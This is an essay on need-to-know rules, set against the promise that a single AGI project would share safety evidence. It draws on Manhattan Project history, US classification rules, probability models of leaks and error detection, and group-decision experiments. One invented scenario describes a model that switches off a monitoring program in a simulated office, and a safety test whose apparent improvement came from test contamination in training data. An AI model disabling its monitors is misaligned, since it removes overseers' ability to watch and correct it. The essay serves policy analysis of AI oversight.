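# Need-to-know rules and shared information in secret projects, from the Manhattan Project to AGI

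## What need-to-know rules are and why they conflict with shared information

Under a need-to-know rule, a person gets only the secret information that their own task requires, however much their superiors trust them. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, applied the rule to most of its workers, and the US government now applies it to everything it classifies. The rule makes spying harder, but it also keeps colleagues from checking each other's work, because they cannot see it.

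The rule matters to AI policy because of a proposal to merge AI projects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as good as skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are competing to build one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether one organisation should do all the work. One argument in favour is that rival companies hide their data from each other, whereas everyone inside a single project could look at everything, so more mistakes would be found. But such a project would also be an attractive target for theft, and governments usually protect such targets with need-to-know rules.

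### How a compartment works

Access begins with a clearance, an official judgement that a person can safely be trusted with secrets up to a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 presidential order on classified information, also requires the person to sign a nondisclosure agreement and to need to know the information. Under the order, that need exists when an official determines that someone requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. Because the need must be for specific information, a general interest in the subject or a high rank is not enough.

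Where this ordinary test seems too loose, officials set up a compartment, a body of information open only to people on a named access list. The best-known American form is the special access program, which restricts access to a particular class of information more tightly than its classification level normally requires. The extra measures may include special eligibility reviews, polygraph tests and cover, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2013), a group that follows government secrecy. Only the director of national intelligence, the attorney general, the secretaries of state, defense, energy and homeland security, and these officials' principal deputies may create such a program, unless the president authorises someone else. They must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its level would not protect it, unless a statute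 requires the program. Under the order, they must also keep the number of people with access "reasonably small".

Suppose a defence program of this kind wants to bring in an engineer. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), somebody who already has access must nominate her. The request explains why she needs to know and includes a screening questionnaire no more than a year old. A security officer reviews the request and makes a recommendation, and an official called the access approval authority decides. If the official approves, the engineer signs a further agreement and attends a security briefing on what the program protects and how. This formal admission to a compartment is called reading in. A program may also have a fixed quota of places that includes security and computer staff, so a reviewer can take a place that somebody else wanted. If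 the engineer later leaves for an assignment of more than 180 days, the program normally debriefs her and ends her access, unless she still needs the information where she is going.

The ban on self-nomination can make errors harder to find. An engineer who suspects that another program has information she needs to solve a problem cannot apply for access. Someone inside that program has to see the connection and nominate her.

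Physical and electronic barriers help enforce the list. A Department of Defense marking manual (2013) requires banner lines on documents, marks on individual portions of text, and labels that control further distribution, so that a reader can tell which program a page belongs to. Special access programs have their own accredited rooms and computer networks. When several programs share a facility and not all the staff are "cross-briefed" (read in to each other's programs), the 2025 manual requires a separate area with controls on what people outside it can see and hear. If someone opens program files in a shared conference room, anyone without access to that program must leave or be kept from seeing the screen.

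People who run these programs complain that the rules hinder communication. In Defense One's *Some secret military programs are getting a little less secret* (2024), John Plumb, then the Pentagon's head of space policy, said the extra controls made it "very difficult to talk back and forth even between components". The Pentagon had just adopted a policy that discourages special access status for space programs and requires a technical reason for it, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD ‘completely rewrites’ classification policy for secret space programs* (2024). Plumb was concerned with getting capabilities to soldiers and allies. He did not claim that the controls had hidden any particular error, so his remark is direct evidence that they hinder communication but only indirect evidence of their effect on mistakes.

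### Three aims that share one set of rules

The most familiar aim is to keep a secret from enemies. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the broad purpose of classification as lowering the chance that people or foreign nations get government information without authorisation and use it to harm the country. Fences, background checks, clearances and encryption serve this aim by guarding the boundary between a project and the outside world. A project could spend as much as it can afford on guarding that boundary and still let everyone inside talk freely.

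Limiting what one spy can take is a different matter, because it starts from the assumption that the boundary has already failed. Imagine a project with ten compartments of equal value and one traitor on the staff. If the traitor has access to a single compartment, the enemy gets a tenth of the secrets; if every file is open to every employee, the enemy may get all of them. The number of traitors is the same either way. (The calculation flatters compartments a little, since fragments can add up. Security officers on the Manhattan Project worried that an enemy network could reconstruct the whole from dropped phrases, names and places, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) recounts.)

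Managers also use need-to-know rules to keep people on their own tasks, even when spying isn't a concern. Keeping people on task was the aim of the "Stick to your knitting!" attitude that prevailed under General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's director. A manager may believe that a chemist who spends an afternoon on the physicists' problem will fall behind on her own.

These aims can require opposite decisions about who may read the same document, such as a report that an AI model failed a safety test. To keep the report from enemies, a project has to stop it from leaving the building, but a vetted colleague may read it. To limit the loss from one spy, someone has to judge how much the report would help a thief, alone or combined with other information its readers can see. A manager who wants people to concentrate on their own work would withhold it from the colleague even if it were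 worthless to every foreign government. Anyone who argues that a secret project needs compartments therefore has to explain which of these aims the compartments are meant to serve.

### The promise of shared information

An AI project has several kinds of information to protect. Model weights are the numbers that a training run produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. Model architecture is the model's internal design, which laboratories guard as a trade secret. Safety evidence is the test results, logs, incident reports and training records that people use to judge whether a model is dangerous. These kinds of information overlap. A detailed training record may reveal much of the architecture, and people can use a good report on how someone got round a model's safeguards to do it again.

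One argument for a single AGI project is that it would make safety evidence easier to share. One organisation could let all its staff see every team's test results, failures and training records. A flaw that one team had already found would not surprise another team months later. People with unusual combinations of expertise could examine each other's results without two companies first having to negotiate a contract.

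Published designs do not always go that far. In Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, safety teams meet regularly to discuss results, and technical staff get a protected channel for dissent. Reports of dangerous capabilities go to the project's leadership, an internal audit team and a separate team that monitors risk. This gives a wide view to a few people rather than to everyone.

An invented example shows what the stronger promise is supposed to achieve. An evaluation team places a model in a simulated office and counts how often it switches off a program that monitors it. The rate falls from 12 per cent of trials in March to 1 per cent in April, after more training, and the team reports that the model has become safer. A separate team, in charge of training data, has a record of every document that went into the April version, including several thousand pages accidentally copied from an internal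 discussion of this very test. Those pages contain the scenario and the answer the testers hoped for.

Neither team can see the problem. The evaluators have no access to the training data, because its composition is a trade secret. The data team has never read the test, because the evaluators restrict it to keep it out of training data. Then an engineer who happens to have access to both searches the training data for sentences from the test and finds hundreds of matches. The April result may show only that the model recognises the scenario, so nobody knows any longer whether it would switch off a monitor in a situation it had not read about.

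This is a cross-compartment error, one that only a person with facts from two or more compartments can see. Both restrictions in the story are sensible, and apart from the accidental copying, no one broke a rule or did careless work in their own compartment. But a need-to-know system requires a reason before it grants access, and the engineer had no reason that would have satisfied an approving official until after she had looked.

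### The conflict as an argument

The tension is visible in the American rules themselves. The preamble of the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), which is the formal title of Executive Order 13526, states that the nation's progress depends on the free flow of information, including within the government, and then that some information must nevertheless stay in confidence. Applied to a single AGI project, the conflict takes this form:

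1. In a single AGI project, all staff can see all the safety evidence, and so catch errors that separate companies would miss.
2. A single project is also the most valuable target for spies and thieves.
3. A target that valuable needs need-to-know rules.
4. Need-to-know rules stop the project's members from seeing all the safety evidence.
5. So the promise of shared information fails.

Premise 2, about the target, is a question of fact. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, gives reasons to believe it. A merged project might provoke more serious attacks than separate companies do, and provoke them earlier, before its defences are ready. The note also gives reasons why a single project could be easier to protect. It would have fewer security systems to go wrong, more money to spend on them and probably the government's best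 protection, although a very large project would also have more people and buildings to watch. Forethought's researchers think that theft would become harder while the motive for it grew, and they do not claim to know which effect is larger. That uncertainty does not undermine the premise, because the project that is hardest to steal from can also be the most attractive target.

Premise 1 mixes fact with policy. A merger removes the companies' commercial reason to hide results from each other, but someone must still write a rule that gives staff access to those results. Forethought's note raises the possibility that teams within one project would keep racing each other, and a racing team has some reason to hide its failures. Whether more readers catch more errors is a separate factual question, which evidence from past projects can help answer.

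The claim that a valuable target needs need-to-know rules is partly true by definition. If the US government ran the project and classified its information, Executive Order 13526 would impose a need-to-know test on all of that information, valuable or not. How strict the rules need to be is a factual question. Before officials create a special access program on grounds of threat, they have to find that ordinary protection would be insufficient for "specific information", and a finding about model weights would not automatically apply to a log of failed tests. Restricting who can read the test log would not slow down a thief who breaks in over the network and copies the weights.

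Premise 4 depends most on the wording of the rules. Under the official definition, a person needs to know whatever their authorised function requires, so a project could make searching for errors part of someone's function. There is precedent in a 2013 Department of Defense instruction, which provided that eligible employees with audit, investigative or oversight duties for special access programs "must be deemed to have need to know". The department has since replaced that instruction with a new edition, *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024). The 2025 manual allows for "portfolios", which give a person access to a group of programs at once. Executive Order 13526 lets agencies waive the need-to-know test for historians, and it requires agencies to make information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who qualify for access.

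There are limits, though, to how broadly a need-to-know rule can be written. If the whole staff of a special access program needed to know everything, the program would no longer have the small readership that the order requires. The order also lets an agency head restrict outside oversight of the most sensitive programs so that the only person from the Information Security Oversight Office with access may be its director. Even under a generous rule, an official still has to approve access, and that official may hear about it if a secret gets out but will probably never hear about an error that a refused applicant would have found.

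Whether the conclusion follows depends on what was promised. If the promise was that every member of the project would see every piece of safety evidence, any working need-to-know rule breaks that promise, and the conclusion follows from the premises. If the point was to catch errors, the step from premise 4 to the conclusion needs more support. In the invented example, the contaminated test was discovered because one engineer had two sets of files. A project might appoint cross-compartment reviewers and give them access to several compartments so that they can look for errors between them. But they would have to compare the right pair of compartments, and ten compartments make forty-five pairs.

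## How limiting access changes the chance of a leak and the chance of catching an error

It takes only one person with access to leak a secret or to catch an error. The same formula therefore gives a rough estimate of both chances, and both rise as more people get access.

### The chance of a leak

Suppose that n people know a secret, and that each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or through carelessness. Each person keeps the secret for the year with probability 1 − p. If nobody's behaviour affects anybody else's, all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

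1 − (1 − p)^n

In an example with invented numbers, n is 1,000 and p is 0.1 per cent. The project averages one leak a year, but some years have several and others have none. The formula gives at least one leak in 63 per cent of years. If all staff can read every file, and a leaker gives away everything they can read, the project loses an average of 63 per cent of its secrets in a year.

Now the managers divide the staff into ten compartments of 100 people, each holding a tenth of the secrets. Each person is as likely to leak as before, so at least one leak still occurs in 63 per cent of years. But each compartment has only a 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5 per cent, chance of a leak in a year, so the expected share of secrets lost in a year falls from 63 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

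Yearly figures make compartments look safer than they are in a long project. With ten compartments, the expected loss reaches 39 per cent over five years if the secrets stay valuable for that long.

Nobody knows the value of p. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used the same expression to estimate how long a large conspiracy could stay hidden. He estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed, basing each estimate on the largest number of people who might have known and the number of years before the exposure. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million per person per year, came from PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme. The highest, about 245 in a million, came from the discredited forensic work of the FBI's laboratory. For the project with 1,000 staff, these values give a yearly chance of a leak of 0.4 per cent and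 22 per cent respectively.

Neither estimate measures spying. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's employees as party to PRISM, which lowers the estimate, but he used only exposed scandals, which may raise it. His leakers were also whistleblowers who wanted the world to know, whereas spies hope no one finds out. Still, p affects the comparison between an open and a compartmented project much less than it affects the totals. Using ten compartments cuts the expected loss by a factor of six to seven in the illustrative case, and by a factor of almost ten if leaks are as rare as the PRISM estimate implies. Grimes similarly thinks that lasting conspiracies probably owe their secrecy more to having few members than to having unusually discreet ones.

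### The chance of catching an error

For errors, let m be the number of people who can see everything they would need to see in order to spot a particular mistake, and let q be the probability that any one of them notices it before it does harm. The chance that somebody catches it is:

1 − (1 − q)^m

Suppose q, the chance that a single reader notices the error, is 1 per cent. A thousand readers will almost surely catch it, missing only about one such error in 23,000, while a hundred readers will catch it 63 per cent of the time. (This matches the earlier figure for 1,000 readers at 0.1 per cent because the expected number of readers who notice is one in both cases.) For a mistake that lies wholly inside one compartment, limiting access to a hundred people therefore reduces the chance of catching it from near certainty to somewhat better than even.

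The formula gives a zero chance of catching a cross-compartment error, because nobody holds both of the facts and m is therefore zero. This is true whatever the value of q, so more careful work within each compartment would not help. Something similar happened at Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's uranium site, where the workers storing enriched uranium did not know that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction.

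The project could appoint 30 cross-compartment reviewers and give them access to all ten compartments. Because finding errors is their whole job, each is assumed to have a 5 per cent chance of noticing a given error, so together they have a 79 per cent chance of catching it. However, their access brings back the danger, almost removed by the compartments, that one person could leak everything. With p still at 0.1 per cent, there is a 3 per cent chance each year that at least one reviewer leaks. If the 30 are added to the original staff, the expected share of secrets lost in a year rises from 9.5 per cent to about 12 per cent, still far below the 63 per cent of the open project.

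Extra reviewers bring diminishing returns in errors caught, while the risk they add grows almost in a straight line:

| Reviewers with full access | Chance of catching a cross-compartment error | Yearly chance that a reviewer leaks everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 79% | 3.0% |
| 60 | 95% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 99% | 9.5% |

The first ten reviewers raise the chance of catching an error by 40 percentage points and the chance of a leak by one point. The last forty together raise each by about four points. The right number of reviewers depends on how bad an uncaught error would be compared with a total theft, which cannot be determined from the formulas.

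If each reviewer could see only two compartments, providing thirty reviewers for each of the 45 pairs would mean hiring 1,350 people. Each compartment would gain 270 outside readers, and the expected yearly loss would rise to about 31 per cent. Full access does better in this calculation because one person who sees all ten compartments can check all 45 pairs, but could leak only five times as much material as someone who checks a single pair. However, a reviewer with two compartments could never leak the whole project. The comparison also assumes that someone who has to read everything is as likely to notice a given error as someone who reads a fifth as much.

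### Where the formulas mislead

Each reviewer's chance of catching a cross-compartment error, q, probably won't stay at 5 per cent as reviewers take on more compartments. Someone responsible for ten compartments has no more time than someone responsible for two, and may end up skimming summaries. If overload cuts q to 1 per cent, the 30 reviewers together catch such an error only 26 per cent of the time.

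The formula for errors also assumes that each reader has an independent chance of catching an error. In practice, reviewers often have the same training and miss the same things. Suppose half of all cross-compartment errors are of a kind that none of the 30 reviewers knows how to recognise, and each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing any given error in the other half. The average value of q is still 5 per cent, but the group now catches 48 per cent of errors instead of 79 per cent, and adding people with the same background could never raise that above 50 per cent. The open project's near certainty of catching an error also depends on its 1,000 readers not all sharing a blind spot.

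Reviewers are probably more likely than other staff to leak, because a foreign intelligence service that can approach only a few people will prefer those who can read everything. If recruiters' attention raises each reviewer's yearly chance of leaking, p, to 1 per cent, the yearly chance of a total loss rises from 3 per cent to 26 per cent. But security officers can vet and watch 30 people far more closely than 1,000. The case for reviewers depends heavily on which effect is larger, and that isn't obvious.

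Leaks are not independent either, although Grimes assumes that they are. One recruited employee can introduce a handler to colleagues, and a thief with a stolen administrator's password may be able to open several compartments in an afternoon. Grimes considers a case in which leaders remove members quickly, and suggests that the resulting panic would make the others more likely to talk. If leaks were independent, the chance that all ten compartments leaked in the same year would be about 6 in 100 billion, which is implausibly low. A common cause can concentrate losses in a few disastrous years without changing the average of 9.5 per cent. Those years matter more than the average if the secret is harmful only when a thief has all of it.

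### Why conversation is a poor substitute for access

A project could try to catch cross-compartment errors without giving anyone a second set of files by having one person from each compartment meet every week to talk. Psychologists have run many experiments on groups in roughly this position, using tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the right answer becomes clear only when members combine facts that each of them holds alone.

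*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes the experiment that began this line of work. Students at Miami University in Ohio had to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts. Candidate A had eight points in his favour and four against, while B and C each had four in favour and four against. Every student read a description alone and handed it back, then joined a group of four to discuss the candidates and agree on one.

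In 18 groups, all four students had read all the facts. In another 38, the researchers divided some of the facts among the members. Each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, a different two for each person. In 21 of these groups, each student also saw all of B's good points and only one of his bad ones, so most arrived preferring B. In the rest, half of each group saw a description that favoured B and half saw one that favoured C. Together, the members of every group had the complete profiles, and the researchers had warned them that their colleagues might know things they did not.

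Candidate A was chosen by 83 per cent of the fully informed groups, but by only seven of the 38 groups with divided facts (18 per cent). Each of those seven included at least two people who had preferred him from the start. Discussion made matters slightly worse where most students had initially favoured B, as individual support for B rose from 61 per cent before the meeting to 75 per cent after it. Stasser and Titus had expected groups divided between B and C to argue more and so bring out more of the hidden facts, but these groups did no better.

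The formula for at least one event again explains part of this. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to all four then has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one. Stasser and Titus add that people in a debate tend to recall and offer whatever supports the candidate they already like. The facts that would have changed the group's mind were therefore less likely to come up, both because fewer members knew each one and because they went against the members' existing preferences.

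These percentages don't measure how often real committees fail. The researchers designed the task so that the common facts would mislead, and called this arrangement the worst case. The students worked from memory, whereas engineers at a meeting could bring their notes. The task also had no provably correct answer. A was best in the sense that other students had rated more of his attributes as desirable.

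The basic result has held up across many later studies, though. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies, covering about 25 years of work, in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication between AI agents, they found that groups spent much more of their discussion on common facts than on unique ones and were significantly less likely to reach the right answer than fully informed groups. In *Information pooling* (1998), Winquist and Larson describe a hidden-profile experiment in which groups of three had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups spent more of the discussion on what they all knew already, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

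More recently, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave such tasks to people and to AI systems. Among people with divided facts, 12.5 per cent had the right answer before discussion and 38.5 per cent after it, compared with 60.4 per cent of people who had all the facts from the beginning. So conversation recovered about half of what the division had cost. Groups of AI agents, built from 15 different models, reached 30.1 per cent after discussion, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7 per cent. (The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may score differently.)

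Li and colleagues then looked for the step at which the agents failed. On 18 of the tasks, groups built from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were right only 3.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers put all of each agent's information into its first message, the figure rose to 92.6 per cent. The agents could evidently reason from the facts but had failed to share them. Sharing every fact may help people less. Later hidden-profile experiments suggest that almost half of human groups would still fail, because people judge new facts by the preference they formed earlier.

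A need-to-know rule forbids full disclosure at the start of a meeting. Li and colleagues also tested a more limited procedure, in which each agent stated one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. GPT-4.1 groups using this procedure scored 80 per cent on the same tasks. A compartmented project could copy it at less risk than opening its files, but it would probably work less well there. In the example task that Li and colleagues publish, each agent has seven common facts and one of its own, so two facts are a quarter of what it knows. An engineer with several thousand pages could only guess which two facts someone in another compartment needs, unless she knew what that person was working on.

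All this favours reviewers who read the files themselves over meetings between people who have each read a part. But in the fully informed groups of the 1985 experiment, students remembered fewer of their chosen candidate's bad points after the discussion than before it. Stasser and Titus suggest that the students had too much information to keep in mind and dropped whatever did not fit. If they are right, a reviewer with ten compartments to read could forget an inconvenient fact in a similar way.

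### When less communication helps

Sharing results can also mislead a group, so some isolation may improve its answers. Zollman's 2007 philosophy paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They initially put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two above 0.5 try it, and by bad luck both get results that count mildly against it. After all four share their results, the most confident researcher's belief falls to 0.46, the others' end up lower, and nobody tries the new treatment again. If she had not heard about her colleague's result, her belief would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial that might have corrected the mistake.

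Zollman simulated groups of researchers who repeatedly chose the method that looked better and saw the results of some or all of the others. Groups arranged in a ring, where each member saw only two neighbours' results, settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer.

In Zollman's original simulations, the old method succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, a difference that is very hard to detect. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of values and found that isolation helped only when the methods were nearly equal, the group was small and each round produced little data. On easier problems, isolation slowed learning.

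Some experiments with people have had results consistent with the original model. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes one in which at least one member of a group found the best solution in 44.1 per cent of trials without communication, compared with 33.3 per cent with full communication. But the average member of the groups without communication did badly, because nobody could learn from the person who had succeeded.

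Ordinary compartments would seldom produce even this benefit. Zollman's researchers all work on the same question, whereas people in different compartments usually work on different ones. Evidence in a ring can also still influence distant members through their neighbours, while a need-to-know rule may block that influence permanently. To get the benefit, managers would have to give two teams the same hard problem, keep them apart for a while, and then let them compare everything.

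The chance of catching an error also depends on whether teams share their evidence or only their conclusions. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews work on information cascades, in which people see one another's conclusions but not the evidence for them. In his example, each person privately draws three marbles from a bag and then announces whether it holds more red or more blue. The fourth person has drawn two blue and one red, but has heard three others announce red. It is rational for her to say red too, and everyone after her reasons similarly. The whole group can therefore be wrong even when their combined draws would give the right answer. A compartmented project runs this risk whenever a team is allowed to announce that a system passed its tests but not to show the data. Reviewers can at least avoid adding to the risk by writing down their own findings before they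 hear anyone else's.

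## How compartments worked in the Manhattan Project and what they hid

Need-to-know rules covered tens of thousands of people in the Manhattan Project and hid at least one mistake that could have killed some of those workers. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had managed the construction of the Pentagon, took charge of the project on 17 September 1942. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes him later defending the compartmentalization of knowledge as "the very heart of security". He wanted every worker to have "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else".

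### How Groves divided the work

Groves inherited the policy from civilians. In 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, which then supervised uranium research, required strict compartments in its subcommittees. Refugee physicists in the United States had already asked colleagues in 1939 not to publish papers on uranium fission. Alan Carr, the senior historian at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told a panel that the scientists themselves drove the early secrecy (Oak Ridge National Laboratory [ORNL], 2023).

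The Army extended compartments from research to construction, purchasing and production. It split up plant blueprints so that each reader learned as little as possible about the whole. Suppliers could not make and assemble an item in the same place, and plant managers divided orders for raw materials among several firms so that no seller could guess what the materials were for. Under the regulations, employees worked in small teams where possible and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. At Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, which used large magnets to separate two forms of uranium, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product. Gladys Owens, who operated equipment there, told a local historian years later, "I didn't have any idea what I was doing."

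Information moved between sites mainly under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves met two laboratory directors, Arthur Compton of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and J. Robert Oppenheimer of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, to settle what their staffs could tell each other. They decided to exchange only data that would benefit the work at both laboratories, and they excluded information on production reactors, weapons and timetables. The agreement named who could take part at each laboratory and specified when to use formal reports, secret letters or visits. Staff could exchange information on the most sensitive matters only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader travelled to Chicago.

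If an agreement did not cover something, project leaders had to apply to Groves or to the district engineer, who from August 1943 was Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

The agreement's test was hard to apply because judging whether a fact would benefit both laboratories required someone who knew what both were doing. If a Chicago chemist thought a result trivial and nobody at Los Alamos knew it existed, neither side would ask to exchange it. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried at the time that the rules might prove too strict. In the weeks after they took effect, the poor links between Los Alamos and the other sites troubled both Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller.

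Groves applied the need-to-know rule regardless of rank, to military officers, members of Congress and the executive branch. He relaxed it for Congress only when the project needed at least $600 million for the 1945 financial year and could no longer draw the money quietly from existing Army funds. In 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and his colleagues briefed the leaders of both houses, who kept the project secret from most other members.

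Groves also claimed that his rule "greatly improved overall efficiency", because it kept people on their own tasks and stopped them from using the project to satisfy their curiosity. Many scientists thought it made the work less efficient. The physicist Edward Condon, who left Los Alamos after a month, compared working under the policy to doing a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". The physicist James Franck conceded after the war that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said that secrecy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

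One group at Los Alamos provides a rough test of the claim about efficiency. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a humorous talk about his years there, Feynman describes a team of technically gifted recruits who ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines. The Army had told them nothing about what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to tell them they were calculating the energy released by a bomb. The team then began working at night without supervision, invented better procedures, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

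That is nine times the earlier rate, but the explanation was not the only cause. Feynman had also replaced a supervisor who had stopped supervising because he was absorbed in making a machine print tables of arctangents, and the team learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. Even so, knowing the purpose of their work evidently did not distract the recruits. Groves's wording would have allowed someone to tell them earlier if the officials applying it had thought that people punching cards needed to know what the work was for.

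### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The best-documented danger concerned the chemical handling of enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs, so the plants at Oak Ridge had to separate it from the much more common uranium-238. At the start of Feynman's story, the staff had produced only tiny amounts of uranium-235 and were practising the chemistry for a larger plant. They also had to measure how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but they never got this right, even with instructions from Los Alamos.

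Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and those below them knew even less. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, said he would have to go there and see what they were doing. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but Segrè insisted and it eventually let him go.

As Segrè walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way, and when they said yes, he asked, "Won't it explode?" Feynman recalls that the Army first complained that Segrè had upset people by letting information in.

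Army officers had considered the danger. They knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required (Feynman suggests 20 kilograms, but doesn't claim to remember exactly), and they knew that the plant would never hold that much. But that figure did not apply to uranium in water. A chain reaction occurs when neutrons from one splitting atom go on to split others. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more effectively. A reaction in water could therefore start with less than a hundredth as much material (Feynman first says a tenth, then corrects himself). The radiation could have killed people nearby, though the reaction would not have destroyed a city.

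The officers had reasoned correctly but from the wrong quantity, because they had one fact from the bomb designers without the conditions under which it held. Nobody at the plant knew to ask about the effect of water, and the people who understood it had not seen how the plant stored its material.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where uranium would accumulate. At Los Alamos, a group under Robert Christy calculated how much could safely come together in water, while Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia, so Feynman went. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but had missed another lot on the other side of the wall, and neutrons could pass between the two.

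Before Feynman left, Oppenheimer gave him the names of technically able people at Oak Ridge who had to attend the meeting. If they were absent, Feynman was to say that "Los Alamos cannot accept the responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant". They attended, but the colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give only safety instructions, without explaining how neutrons behave. He replied that people could not follow rules unless they understood how the rules worked, and he used Oppenheimer's sentence to insist on a full explanation. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

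The simple, immediate remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes farther apart. But once the engineers knew the reason, they formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. When Feynman returned a few months later, they showed him blueprints meant to ensure that no single stuck valve could let a dangerous amount of uranium build up. He pointed at a symbol he did not recognise and asked what would happen if that valve stuck, mainly to find out whether it was a valve. The engineers traced the pipes and found a flaw there.

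Because Feynman had explained the principle to the engineers, they could apply it to valves and evaporators and look for errors that he had no time to find. A list of safe distances sent from Los Alamos could not have covered a plant that nobody had yet designed.

Feynman was an entertainer, and he told the story, including its dialogue, from memory long after the war. The National Counterintelligence Center confirms that most workers generally did not know exactly what their plant produced. When Segrè arrived, the plant had too little enriched uranium to be dangerous yet, and someone else might have noticed the problem before it had more. But Segrè noticed it on a trip he had made for another purpose, after the Army had tried to stop him from going.

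### The Navy's way of enriching uranium

Thermal diffusion was a third way of separating uranium isotopes, alongside the electromagnetic method used at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant and the gaseous diffusion used at its K-25 plant. It used tall columns with a hot surface and a cold one. The lighter uranium-235 drifts slightly towards the heat, so liquid from one end of the column contains a little more of it. Philip Abelson, a physicist, developed the process for the US Navy, which wanted nuclear power for submarines. He worked outside the Manhattan Project because President Roosevelt had made the bomb an Army programme and ordered that the Navy be kept out of its deliberations.

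The project's leaders knew about Abelson's process. OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, an account from the US Department of Energy, records that the government's Uranium Committee had evaluated it in 1940. In the summer of 1942, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientific administrators who oversaw the bomb programme, received reports on it and concluded that thermal diffusion would take too long to make a major contribution. Bush visited Abelson in January 1943 and encouraged the Navy to give him more support. A thorough review soon afterwards recommended expanding the work, but not as a replacement for gaseous diffusion, which scientists understood better in theory.

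By spring 1944 both Y-12 and K-25 were in serious trouble. Abelson, who was building a plant with 100 columns at the Philadelphia Navy Yard, knew that gaseous diffusion was going badly. In his own account, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*, he was told to bring a summary of his progress to the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight o'clock one evening. There he met William Parsons, a naval officer who also led the ordnance division at Los Alamos. According to another account from the museum, Abelson's news reached Oppenheimer through a memo to Teller.

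Late in April, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that thermal diffusion deserved a closer look. He suggested feeding the slightly enriched uranium from Abelson's columns into Y-12 until engineers solved the problems at K-25. Earlier reviewers had asked whether thermal diffusion could replace gaseous diffusion, and had reasonably said no. To see that it could usefully do part of the job, someone had to know both what Abelson's columns could produce and what Y-12 could do with it.

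Groves had not kept up with the Navy's progress, but he saw the point at once. He sent a group to Philadelphia and then ordered a thermal diffusion plant with 2,142 columns, S-50, for Oak Ridge. He gave the contractor ninety days to bring it into operation, and according to the museum, the builders finished in 69 days. Groves later recalled that the process raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 per cent to perhaps 1.4 or 1.8 per cent before the material went on to the other plants.

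Oppenheimer's letter came nearly two years after the first reports to Bush and Conant, but compartments can't explain all of that time. Until the review in early 1943, the leaders had the facts and based a technical judgement on them. After the review, the Navy's separation may have kept them from revising that judgement, so compartments plausibly caused a delay of at most a little over a year.

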